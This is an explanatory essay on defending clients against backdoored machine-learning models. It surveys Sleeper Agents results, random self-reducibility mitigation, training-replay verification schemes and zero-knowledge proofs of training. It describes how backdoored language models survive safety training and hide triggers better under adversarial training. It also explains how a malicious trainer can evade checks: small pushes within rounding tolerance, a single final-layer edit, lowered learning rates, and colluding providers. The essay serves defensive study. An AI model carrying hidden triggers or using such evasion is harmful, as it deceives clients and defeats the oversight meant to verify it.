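In the "Sleeper Agents" experiments of 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere applied standard safety training to language models with the insecure-code backdoor that Microsoft later used to test its scanner. They used fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The backdoors could survive all three methods, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

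Training corrects the behaviour that shows up during training, and a backdoor doesn't show up without its trigger. If a scanner such as Microsoft's recovers the trigger, the client can train against it directly, but that requires finding the backdoor first.

### Asking about random inputs instead

The 2024 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues works for triggers of any size, and a client needs only to query the model, not to have its weights. It relies on random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that means the answer for any input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. Computer scientists began using the idea in the 1980s, including to correct programs with occasional bugs.

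Here is a small linear example. Let *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, where both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 100. The client wants *f*(10, 20). The correct answer is 29, the remainder of 130, but the trainer has built the model to answer 0 for this input. The client does the following:

1. Pick a random pair *r*, say (47, 88), and ask the model for *f*(*r*). It answers 76.
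2. Ask for *f*(*x* + *r*). The sum is (57, 108), which wraps around to (57, 7), and the model answers 4.
3. Subtract. 4 − 76 is −72, which wraps around to 29.
4. Repeat with fresh values of *r* and take the majority result.

The model never receives (10, 20). Taken separately, *r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any pair, so the trainer can't make the model fail on them without making it wrong on a noticeable share of all inputs. If the model is wrong on 1% of pairs, a round fails at most 2% of the time, and the majority answer from 15 rounds is wrong less than once in a billion times.

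This method spreads its questions over the whole range of inputs, where the client has already checked that the model is usually correct. Smoothing lacks this protection because its noisy copies all lie near the original input, where the trainer can corrupt every answer.

### Global and local mitigation

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice among the many functions accurate enough to pass the client's test. A defence has to replace that choice with a model from a "canonical" distribution, which the client defines without reference to the delivered model. One example is the distribution of models the client would have got by training honestly. A client who would trust a model from that distribution can also trust the output of the defence, because the two are essentially the same.

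A global mitigator outputs a complete clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and outputs only the answer the clean model would give for it, as in the example with remainders. Both must use far fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the client could discard the delivered model and train another.

The attacker may choose the input, which makes this setting harder for the defender than the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the trigger is random. But the attacker has no influence over the true function, and the client has to know in advance that this function belongs to a suitable class. The delivered model also has to be accurate on average, which the client can test with labelled examples.

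### From remainders to ordinary numbers

The example works because remainders wrap around. Suppose instead that the inputs are ordinary numbers between 0 and 1, and *x* is 0.9. Then *x* + *r* is above 1 for nine out of ten choices of *r*. Nobody has tested the model on inputs above 1, and the trainer can make it give any answer there.

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing two random points that lie on a straight line with *x*. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted region. The client queries the model at both points, uses the line through the two answers to estimate the value at *x*, and takes the median estimate over many rounds. This requires no labelled examples beyond those used for the accuracy check, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs *n*. Learning a linear function from scratch requires at least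 on the order of *n* examples.

The drawback is that small errors grow. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface. With 100 input numbers and *x* at the centre of a ball of radius 1, the two points are on average about 0.99 from *x* and 0.01 apart. Extending the line between them back to *x* can turn an error of 1 in the model's answers into an error of nearly 200. The trainer can put the result anywhere within the guaranteed error margin.

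A refined version prevents the trainer from pushing the average result up or down, if the noise in the true labels is harmless. The error for *n* inputs still grows roughly as *n*^0.9, so ignoring constants, the error for 1,000 inputs is about 500 times the error for one, instead of 1,000 times.

### Which tasks it covers

The local method also covers polynomials, but the errors grow much faster. For degree *d*, the factor is (*nd*²)^*d*, again ignoring constants. With 100 inputs and degree 2, that is 160,000, so the delivered model would have to be extremely accurate to begin with.

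The global method covers functions that Goldwasser and colleagues call Fourier-heavy. Any function of *n* bits is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some group of the bits. A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero weights is very small. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are Fourier-heavy.

The client first uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to query the delivered model and list the parities with large weights. If the model is accurate on average, the list will include all the important ones, whatever backdoor the model contains. The client then estimates the weights from trusted examples and builds a new model that doesn't depend on the trainer's malicious choices. The method assumes that all combinations of input bits are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

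For many of these tasks, the client hardly needs a trainer. A bank whose loan decisions followed a linear formula could fit the formula on a laptop. Using a trainer saves the client more computation for Fourier-heavy functions whose parities involve up to about log *n* bits. With 1,000 input bits and parities of 10 bits each, the obvious way to learn from random examples would have to search through about 10^23 parities, while the client can use the delivered model to find the few that matter.

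The guarantee doesn't cover general neural networks because of the tasks people use them for. It would cover a deep network that approximates a linear function, since the method doesn't use the weights. But nobody knows a formula that gives the label of a photograph of a boot from the labels of random, unrelated photographs. Adding random pixels to the boot produces static, and subtracting one label from another is meaningless. The task must have some structure, because if the true labels were random, the answers for other inputs would carry no information about the one the client wants. Goldwasser and colleagues don't know exactly which structure is necessary.

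Vafa asks, as an open question, whether natural language is random self-reducible "in any meaningful sense". Having another model reword a prompt wouldn't qualify, because the new prompt has to keep the original's meaning and so stays close to it. Rewording would probably destroy a signature hidden in the choice between synonyms, but a trigger that is a topic would survive.

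## The case for re-running parts of the training

Inspection and mitigation start from the finished model, but a client who wrote a training specification can instead check the training by having someone else repeat parts of it and comparing the results. The checker looks for any departure from the agreed procedure, so the type of backdoor and how well it is hidden in the weights don't matter. Honest training doesn't produce a signature-checking circuit or an edited final layer, so a trainer who adds one has to depart from the procedure at some point in the run.

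Re-running parts of the training does not by itself catch backdoors hidden in a network's starting randomness, because the trainer carries out every step correctly. It helps against them only if the client also controls that randomness.

### How often a replay catches a change

Each training step takes the current weights, a batch of examples and the optimiser state (running averages that the training program keeps from earlier steps), and computes the next weights. Anyone who has these can repeat the step without repeating the ones before it. A replay check works like this:

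1. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which examples went into each batch.
2. The trainer publishes a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. This commits the trainer to one version of events.
3. The verifier picks steps at random and asks for the checkpoints before and after them.
4. The verifier repeats those steps and compares the results with the trainer's.

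The verifier has to wait until the trainer has committed to the hashes before choosing which steps to re-run, since otherwise the trainer could be honest on only those steps. The verifier should also check that the delivered model matches the last hash, or the trainer could edit the file after the run.

Suppose the trainer altered *k* steps, and the verifier replays each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. One altered step escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

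1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the verifier re-runs each step with probability *p* = 5%, the chance of checking at least one altered step is about 40% if the trainer altered 10 steps and about 99.4% if the trainer altered 100. This makes re-running an efficient defense against someone who spreads poisoned examples over a long run.

Replaying a random sample of training steps works poorly against someone who needs to tamper with only one. Choudhary and colleagues plant their backdoor with a single edit to the last layers of a finished classifier. Snoogle could train the bank's model honestly, make the edit, and record the edited weights as the result of the last step. A verifier who replays 5% of the steps has a 5% chance of catching this, and would have to replay 95% of them to raise the chance to 95%. A verifier who always replays the last few steps would force Snoogle to make the edit earlier and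 hope that the backdoor survived the rest of the training.

The formula also assumes that a replay always detects an altered step. If it does so only with probability *q*, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*k*. For *p* = 5%, *k* = 10 and *q* = 1/2, that is 22% instead of 40%. If the trainer can keep every change too small for the verifier to detect, *q* is zero, and so is the chance of detection for any *k*.

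### Proof-of-Learning and the room inside a tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned replay into a protocol for neural networks. It was meant for companies that want to prove they trained a model someone else claims, and for model owners who want to check the work of hired machines. The trainer logs the intermediate weights and the batch indices, and the verifier repeats whichever steps it chooses. Apart from the extra logging, the training doesn't change.

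Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log takes at least as much work as training, because a forger who has only the final weights would have to run gradient descent backwards. That might deter a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, but not Snoogle, which has already trained the model and only needs to hide what it did during training.

The logs also turned out to be easier to forge than this argument suggests. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several papers that found ways to forge them. Congyu Fang and all seven of the original researchers wrote one of these papers, *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023).

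The weak point of re-running a step is comparing the verifier's result with the trainer's. Two machines that run the same step correctly get slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept any result within some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is a distance of 0.01, and the trainer wants to end up at a distance of 1 from where honest training leads. The trainer can push the weights by 0.01 in each of 100 steps, provided that the training in between doesn't undo the pushes. The verifier starts each replay from the trainer's own checkpoint, so it finds a difference of 0.01 every time and never measures the total.

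Shorter replays allow a tighter tolerance, but that may not be enough. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked Proof-of-Learning with changes designed to stay within the tolerance, and some attacks succeeded even when the log contained every step.

### Why honest machines disagree

The tolerance is necessary because of hardware nondeterminism, which comes mostly from rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

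A graphics chip (GPU) divides each large sum among thousands of threads. Chips with different numbers of processing units divide it differently, and memory delays affect which partial result arrives first. Even when Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version and random seed and turned on every setting for deterministic computation, three types of GPU produced different weights. Models trained on different GPUs can have about the same overall accuracy but disagree on many individual inputs.

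One way to deal with this is to remove the differences so that the verifier can require an exact match. The other is to measure how large the differences get when the trainer is honest, and reject anything larger.

### Making the numbers match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer and an auditor calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation, such as one layer of the network. Differences between the two results start in the last digits, so rounding removes nearly all of them. Occasionally, though, the results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 7.499 and the auditor gets 7.501, rounding to whole numbers gives 7 and 8, and the two runs diverge from there.

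The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding directions for the auditor to copy. Copying every direction would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 7.001 and rounds down to 7, an auditor who gets 6.999 and also rounds down gets 6. So the trainer logs a direction only when a result is close to the halfway point between two permitted values. Otherwise, the auditor rounds to the nearest permitted value.

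With this method, the trainer and the auditor got identical weights on three different Nvidia GPUs when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. A dishonest trainer can still use the log to slightly influence the auditor's results. The auditor can limit this by following the log only when their own result is also close to halfway between two rounded values, so that no entry can move a number by more than one unit in its last digit.

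An exact match makes disputes easy to settle. Each party hashes its checkpoints and builds a Merkle tree by hashing those hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. If the roots are the same, every checkpoint is the same. If they differ, the parties compare the two hashes below the root, follow the first one that differs, and repeat. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten rounds of this binary search lead to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then has to repeat only the computation between that checkpoint and the one before it.

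The judge can penalise the trainer for cheating or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. The procedure does not expose an auditor who finds a discrepancy and keeps quiet. To guard against this, a client can hire several auditors, only one of whom needs to be honest.

The auditor repeats the whole run, so *p* is 1 and the auditor detects even a single altered step. This takes at least as much computation as the original training. Srivastava and colleagues call their scheme optimistic because the client accepts the model by default and calls an auditor only if something looks wrong. However, a client whose model has an undetectable backdoor will never see anything wrong. To be protected, the client has to order audits without suspecting anything, either for every model or for a random selection.

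Verde, a 2025 verification system for machine learning, gets exact matches without a rounding log. Its library of reproducible operators makes every supported chip add numbers in the same fixed order, so honest machines produce identical bits. The client gives the same job to more than one trainer. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute down to one step, then to one operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. The client gets the right result as long as at least one trainer is honest. Fixing the order slows the work, because chips run fastest when they can add numbers in any order.

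### Measuring how much honest results differ

Hengrui Jia also led the 2025 work on Replicate Training To Detect, which doesn't require control over rounding or even random seeds. Jia and colleagues divide the training into sub-runs, typically about 2,000 steps long, and one cloud provider runs all of them. For some sub-runs, the client also sends the same starting weights, data and settings to several other providers, then measures the distance between every pair of returned models.

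Honest providers all train the model on the same task, so their models end up close together. A malicious provider also trains in a backdoor, which moves its model away from the honest ones and from those of malicious providers with different backdoors. The client needs an estimate of how many providers are honest to work out how many pairs of models should be close. It then finds the tightest cluster of that many distances and uses a statistical test to decide whether the main provider belongs to it.

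In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues simulated 16 providers. Eight were honest, and the other eight each planted a different backdoor. Over 15 rounds with different settings, the test classified 239 of 240 providers correctly. It caught all 120 malicious providers, and its one mistake was flagging an honest provider early in training.

These results depend on how the client measures distance. If the client compares weights directly, a malicious provider can lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The weights then hardly move from their shared starting point, but the model still learns the backdoor. Jia and colleagues therefore compare behaviour, by blacking out parts of some reference pictures and measuring how each model's answers change. Attackers who knew the method, and even which pictures the client would use, failed to get their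 backdoored models close enough to the honest ones.

A lower learning rate can also hide a backdoor from Neural Cleanse, which searches for small trigger patches. When the trainer used a learning rate a hundred times lower for the backdoored examples than for the clean ones, Neural Cleanse missed about half of the models. The lower rate makes the backdoor weaker, so the attacker's target class stands out less from the others.

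Replicate Training To Detect relies heavily on malicious providers not colluding. Colluders could all return the same backdoored model. Their copies would be even closer to each other than honest models are, so they could form the tightest cluster. Jia and colleagues tested a mild version of this, in which three providers each returned five models and one provider's five were identical and backdoored. The test still detected that provider, because ten of the 15 models were honest. If at least half of the models come from colluders, the client may well accuse the honest providers. Providers could cause this problem without communicating if they rent their machines from the same company or run the same compromised software.

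The method also needs around six honest providers to be more than 95% accurate. With fewer, Jia and colleagues had to use another test, with a threshold they picked to suit their own results. When they raised the learning rate tenfold for every provider, the honest models spread out so much that the cluster was hard to find. Their measure of behaviour works only for classifiers, so the method doesn't yet cover models that write text or produce images.

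Su and colleagues set their limit on gradients instead of models. Before the job starts, someone trains honestly for a short stretch on several types of chip and records how much each number in the gradient varies between them. The percentiles of these differences, multiplied by three for safety, become the limit. After the trainer has committed to the checkpoints, a random draw selects the stretches to audit, and each member of a committee replays them. Using the same batch, they calculate the gradient at the endpoint they reached and at the one the trainer claimed. If any percentile of the differences is over the limit, they reject the run.

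They use gradients because later parts of a training step, such as clipping and scaling, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They use a range of percentiles because a single total could hide a large change to a few numbers among millions of tiny ones.

The committee rejected at most 0.43% of honest stretches, even without the safety factor. When it applied a limit from one dataset to another, with the safety factor, it rejected at most 1.1%. It caught every attack in the experiments, including skipped batches, outdated gradients, lower precision, altered data, and an adaptive attack that pushed the model towards a chosen behaviour as hard as the limit allowed. Su and colleagues report that the adaptive attack got past Proof-of-Learning and Replicate Training To Detect in at least one setting each.

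This evidence is stronger than Proof-of-Learning's, but it covers only particular attacks. Su and colleagues don't claim to catch deviations that barely affect the gradient, and they leave out attacks on the optimiser state. A trainer who thinks of a better attack than theirs could still stay within the limit.

### Paying for the steps nobody replays

If the committee audits only a few stretches of the training, a trainer who alters one stretch will probably go undetected. Su and colleagues try to make this unprofitable by requiring the trainer to put down a deposit. A trainer who fails an audit loses part or all of the deposit, along with the fee for the job.

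Suppose an audit has a 5% chance of catching Snoogle, honest trainers fail 0.5% of audits, and the backdoor is worth a million dollars to Snoogle and saves it no computing costs. Then honesty pays better only if

(0.05 − 0.005) × (fee + penalty) > 0.95 × $1 million

so the fee and the penalty have to add up to more than about $21 million. This could work against a company that cuts corners to save electricity. It works less well against someone who wants a backdoor in a bank or a widely used language model, because the backdoor may be worth more than any deposit a trainer could afford. An attacker with political motives may not care about the money at all, and Su and colleagues explicitly assume that everyone involved does.

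### Making each check cheaper

A client can get a higher *p* for the same money if each replay costs less. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating only part of each step. Its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, is meant for cases such as a team supervisor checking a developer's work. The developer trains a language model for one step and reports the new weights and the recipe, and the supervisor checks the step before the next one begins. The supervisor can therefore catch a backdoor attempt within minutes, before the developer has used up the rest of the budget.

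A training step consists of a forward pass, which computes the model's answers, and a backward pass, which works out the gradient one layer at a time from the output back to the input. The backward pass takes about twice as long. The supervisor does the forward pass but goes back through only the last layer, or the last few, and compares the new weights there. That should take roughly a third as long as a full step, and the best speed-up Seddik and colleagues measured was about threefold.

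The tests covered four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In three of them, the last layer moved noticeably further than in honest training even when only 10% of the examples in a batch contained a backdoor trigger. The fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, showed a clear shift only at 50%, unless the supervisor also re-ran a few of the layers before the last one. Yet 10% was enough to make Llama refuse 56% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. The supervisor could also tell when the developer had secretly trained for extra steps between reports.

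However, the supervisor never compares the earlier layers, and takes them from the developer's own checkpoint at the start of the next step. A developer who trained on clean data and then edited an early layer by hand would pass every check. The protocol is a reasonable defence against an insider who slips examples into the data, but not against a trainer who edits weights. It also requires identical hardware on both sides and doesn't suit LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original layers unchanged.

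Storage is another drawback. With a common optimiser, a checkpoint for a model with 2 billion weights is about 24 gigabytes, so saving every step of a 100,000-step run would take 2.4 petabytes. Su and colleagues save only every 2,000th step, which reduces storage by a factor of 1,996 for the language model Qwen3. But a verifier then has to replay 2,000 steps at a time, and a trainer who makes 2,000 changes within one stretch faces only one chance of an audit, so *k* is 1.

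A client could avoid replay by checking the model for signs that it was trained on the declared data. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed this in 2023. Their method relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just trained on. It can show that the trainer used the declared data, but it is bad at showing that the trainer used nothing else, which a client worried about poisoned examples needs to know.

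### Sketches in place of checkpoints

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) records a short sketch of the weights at each step instead of saving a full checkpoint. To make a sketch, a program multiplies each weight matrix by a few fixed random directions and hashes the results. With 10 directions and 1,000 weights in each row, for example, someone would have to change at least 11 weights in a row to leave all 10 of that row's results the same.

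For every step, the program records the sketch before and after, along with hashes of the optimiser state and the data. It uses these records to generate a random number that determines whether it replays the step. The trainer can't predict this number before committing to the result. In the experiments, the program replayed 1% of the steps. The program signs each record and links it to the previous one, and the trainer publishes the whole chain. A verifier can check the chain on a single processor core, without repeating any training.

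If the sketch reveals the change, the replay formula applies with *p* = 1%. The program then has a 63% chance of catching a trainer who alters 100 steps, and a 99% chance if the trainer alters about 460. Liu and Sharma added undeclared data to training runs in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, and the program caught it almost every time. But they spread this data evenly over each run. A trainer who needed to alter only one step would have a 99% chance of avoiding detection.

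A trainer might also keep trying until no replay includes an altered step. With 100 altered steps, this would take fewer than three attempts on average. The verifier therefore has to register every attempt in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure.

The formal guarantee is much weaker for changes that the sketch misses. When the program replays a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly. If the trainer changed 11 weights out of 2 billion, the chance that the program replays a given step and picks one of those 11 is about one in 18 billion, so the proof covers this case but offers practically no protection.

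Such a change may be hard to exploit, though. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-weight model's output on chosen text without changing the sketch or the rest of the model's behaviour. The sketch revealed every modified model they report. This is encouraging, but they tested one kind of search on one small model, and the trainer can study the sketch for as long as they like because its directions are public.

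### A checker on the trainer's own machine

In the other schemes, someone outside the trainer's control does the replay, but Liu and Sharma have the trainer's own machine do it, which is why their verification takes so little compute. They also assume the trainer is malicious and controls the training script, data, memory and storage. Their scheme therefore depends on the attesting program, one small part of the software that picks the steps to replay and signs the records.

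Liu and Sharma give the trainer a scrambled version of the program that signs the training record, with the signing keys hidden inside. They describe it as an engineering assumption that the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record. If that assumption is wrong, a trainer who obtains the keys can sign a perfect record for any model. The program also shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against tampering there "best-effort". They suggest replacing the scrambled program with cryptographic proofs of its execution, which would be slower.

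The trainer can also keep the training procedure secret and publish only its hash. This protects trade secrets, but the replay then shows only that the trainer used the same procedure throughout. If the procedure includes a second, malicious objective in the loss, every replay will repeat it, so a client worried about backdoors has to read the procedure itself.

### Costs, secrets and trust

The schemes differ most in who gets to see the data and who has to be honest:

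| Scheme | Largest model tested | Extra computation | Who sees the data | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled rounding | GPT-2, 117 million weights | At least one more full run per audit | The auditor | At least one auditor |
| Replicate Training To Detect | Image classifiers and BERT, a small language model | Share of the run repeated × number of other providers | Every provider | About six providers, and the malicious ones must not collude |
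| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | From about a third of a step for each step checked | The auditor | The auditor |
| OVIG | Qwen3, 4 billion weights, of which at most about 1 billion were trained | 14.3% | Anyone, since the task is public | Most of the committee |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion weights | At most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | Nobody, unless the trainer reveals it | Nobody, if the attesting program can't be forged |

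The percentages aren't directly comparable because the methods give different amounts of protection. The overheads of 14.3% for OVIG and 19% for Training Witnesses are for random checks that could easily miss a single altered step. Controlled rounding has an overhead of at least 100% and misses no altered steps. Replicate Training To Detect can have an even higher overhead. If the client repeats a fifth of the run with 15 other providers, the extra work equals three full runs, and a trainer who attacks in just one sub-run still has an 80% chance of avoiding the check.

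For the bank, disclosure may be the bigger obstacle. It already had to show its customers' loan applications to Snoogle, and it may not be allowed to send them to six more companies, let alone publish them. Training Witnesses avoids this problem, but the bank would have to trust a program running on Snoogle's machine.

None of the experiments used a model close in size to the largest language models. Replaying 1% of the steps should take about 1% of the training compute at any size, but the verifier needs a machine that can hold the whole model and run each step the same way the original cluster did. For the largest models, few organisations besides the laboratories that train them have such a machine, and those that do may be competitors.

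A laboratory guarding against its own insiders has an easier task, because it can re-run training steps on a second cluster in the same company, with the same chips and without showing the data to anyone new. It only has to have different people run the two clusters, since an insider with access to both could alter the training and the check together.

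## The case for cryptographic proof and trusted hardware

A replay check needs someone with a large enough machine to repeat the work, and it can miss any step that nobody repeats. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both problems. The trainer delivers a short file along with the model, and anyone can check the file in seconds without seeing the data. Even a trainer who departed from the agreed procedure in one step out of a million would have a negligible chance of producing a file that passes.

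Making the cryptographic proof takes far more computation than the training itself. Secure chips offer a similar assurance with much less computation, but the client has to trust a chip in the trainer's building. With either method, a trainer who chooses the random numbers could still plant a backdoor.

### What the proof establishes

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as proving that someone correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about either. A commitment is a short string that ties its sender to one version of a file without revealing its contents.

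The bank supplied the loan data, so it can compute the dataset commitment itself and would notice if Snoogle's proof used a different commitment. As with a replay check, the bank also has to compare the delivered model with the commitment to the final weights.

The guarantee holds only against trainers with limited computing power, so it relies on cryptographic assumptions, as the backdoors do. Several of these systems assume that nobody can compute discrete logarithms in certain groups, but a large quantum computer could. The lattice problems that hide the Fourier-feature backdoor would probably stay hard, so a trainer with one might be able to forge the proof and still hide the backdoor.

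### From a training run to a proof

The construction has four parts:

1. The trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and the weights after each update.
2. The proof system expresses each update as equations between the committed numbers.
3. The trainer proves that the equations hold.
4. The trainer combines the proofs for all the updates.

The equations use whole numbers that wrap around at a very large prime, so the trainer first converts fractions by multiplying them by a fixed scale and rounding. Multiplication and addition then translate directly. Other operations need a trick, and Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, found one for the ReLU. For each number *z* that enters a ReLU, the trainer commits to its size *z′* and a bit *s*, which is 0 if *z* is negative and 1 otherwise. If *a* is the ReLU's output, and *g*_a and *g*_z are the gradients on its output and input sides,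 three equations describe what should happen:

*z* = *z′*(2*s* − 1), *a* = *z′s*, *g*_z = *g*_a*s*

For *z* = −3, the size is 3 and the bit is 0, so the output and the gradient are both 0, as they should be for a negative number. The verifier can check all three equations at once by picking a random number *r*, multiplying the error in the second equation by *r* and the error in the third by *r*², and checking that the three errors add up to zero. If any equation is false, at most two values of *r* would still make the sum zero, out of roughly 2^255 possible values in a typical system.

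The trainer also has to prove that *s* is 0 or 1 and that *z′* isn't negative. Without the second condition, *z′* = −3 and *s* = 1 would satisfy the equations and let −3 through the ReLU unchanged. Proof software that omitted this condition would accept false proofs, so someone has to audit the software as well.

### Checking a long sum without adding it up

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers, and a claim about such a product amounts to a claim about a long sum. Most of these systems prove such claims with a method called sumcheck. For example, let *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy*, and suppose Snoogle claims that the four values of *f* where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

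1. Snoogle adds up the values over *y* but leaves *x* open, and sends the result, 7*x* + 2. The bank sets *x* to 0 and then to 1, gets 2 and 9, and checks that they add up to 11.
2. The bank picks a random *x*, say 5, for which the formula gives 37. Snoogle sends *f*(5, *y*) = 11 + 15*y*. The bank gets 11 and 26 for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and checks that they add up to 37.
3. The bank picks a random *y*, say 4, for which the new formula gives 71. It checks that *f*(5, 4) is 71.

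If Snoogle claimed a total of 12, it would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 8*x* + 2. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at the bank's random *x*. Snoogle then has to defend that value in the next round, and the last check exposes it.

Each variable takes one round, so a sum of a million terms needs about 20 rounds. In a real proof, *f* contains secret data and weights. The bank can't calculate the last value itself, so Snoogle reveals that single value and proves that it agrees with the commitments. A hash of the messages so far can replace the bank's random choices, so Snoogle can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

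### Combining a million proofs

A training run has many steps, and a client doesn't want a separate proof for each. In Kaizen, a system built by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, each proof shows that the trainer did the current step correctly and that the proof for the previous steps was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and its size stays the same however long the run was.

In zkDL, Sun and colleagues stack the same operation from many layers and steps into one large table and prove all the copies together. The order of the operations doesn't matter because the trainer has already committed to the numbers that connect the layers. The commitments for *N* stacked operations grow in proportion to √*N* instead of *N*, so 10,000 operations need about 100 times the space of one.

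Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every chip, so an exact proof doesn't need the tolerance that an attacker can exploit in some replay schemes. But Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, approximate some operations and accept any update within a small tolerance of the expected result. A valid proof might therefore not rule out the kind of small, repeated pushes that worked against Proof-of-Learning.

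### What the proofs cost

The first practical systems handled only very simple models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) proved the training of a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. The newest systems, from Akgül and colleagues and from Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), handle language models, partly because they cover only LoRA fine-tuning and so don't have to prove any updates to the original weights. *zkLoRA*, the system from Liao and colleagues, proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update to the LoRA weights on LLaMA models with up to 13 billion weights.

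Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected the costs of several earlier systems, including ZKAudit from 2024, and added their own. A notice from IACR (2023), an association of cryptographers, gives figures for the first version of zkDL. The systems ran on different hardware, so only large differences mean much:

| System | What one proving run covers | Weights | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
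|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A whole logistic regression | 1,000 | About 70 minutes, including preparation | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | 9 kB | 0.006 seconds |
| zkDL, first version | One training step | 200 million | Under a minute | Under 20 kB | – |
| zkDL, revised | One training step | 10 million | Under a second | – | – |
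| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 0.13 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step | Small added matrices | 17 to 31 seconds | 4 to 6 MB for the whole run | Under 0.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation, no training | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 2 to 3 minutes to commit | 17 to 20 MB | Under half a second |

Checking a proof takes little computation in almost every row, and the trainer does nearly all of the work. An ordinary training step would take a graphics chip something like ten milliseconds, and Kaizen takes roughly 90,000 times as long to prove it. A single pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 16 takes 3,125 steps, or about a month of proving, and training usually takes dozens of passes.

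zkDL is much faster, partly because it runs on graphics chips. Ordinary training needs about six arithmetic operations per weight and example, so a step with 10 million weights and a batch of 64 needs about 4 billion. A chip that does 10 trillion a second finishes in under half a millisecond, and a proof that takes one second is then over 2,000 times slower. A pass through CIFAR-10 would take up to 13 minutes to prove, which a bank with a small model could live with.

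If proving is 1,000 times slower than training, proving a large language model's three-month training run would take 250 years on the same cluster. Liu and Sharma call proof-based methods "usually too slow to be practical". For the price of one proof, a client who can show the data to an auditor could pay for hundreds of complete re-runs, and a single re-run by an honest auditor catches every altered step.

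Fine-tuning is the most promising case. At the speeds Akgül and colleagues report, a trainer could prove 1,000 steps in five to nine hours, or faster by proving steps in parallel. They report that the simplified arithmetic raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2% to 3%. These are their own figures, from a preprint. The proof also starts from the original model's weights, so if those already contain a backdoor, a correct proof of fine-tuning won't reveal or remove it.

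zkLLMPoT, whose row looks the most impressive, proves how a finished model scores on a test, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. This order prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test, but it gives no protection against a black-box undetectable backdoor, because the auditor's texts won't contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance. They also calculated their times by adding up separate measurements on synthetic numbers, rather than timing a complete proof.

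### When checking takes less work than training

For one class of problems, a proof can cover less computation than the training did. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) study training with differential privacy in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, which first appeared in December 2025. Differential privacy guarantees that the finished model reveals very little about whether any one person was in the data, and trainers usually achieve it by adding random noise.

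Nobody can verify a training service's privacy guarantee just by submitting test datasets, because a dishonest service could adapt the signature backdoor. It could check a few designated bits of each dataset for a valid signature and skip the privacy protection if it finds one.

Their solution works for convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl. Finding the bottom of the bowl may take many steps, but checking that a point is at the bottom takes only one calculation of the gradient, which should be almost zero. The method works like this:

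1. The trainer takes half of the examples and finds a point close to the minimum of the loss, plus a penalty for moving far from the starting point.
2. The trainer adds random noise to the result.
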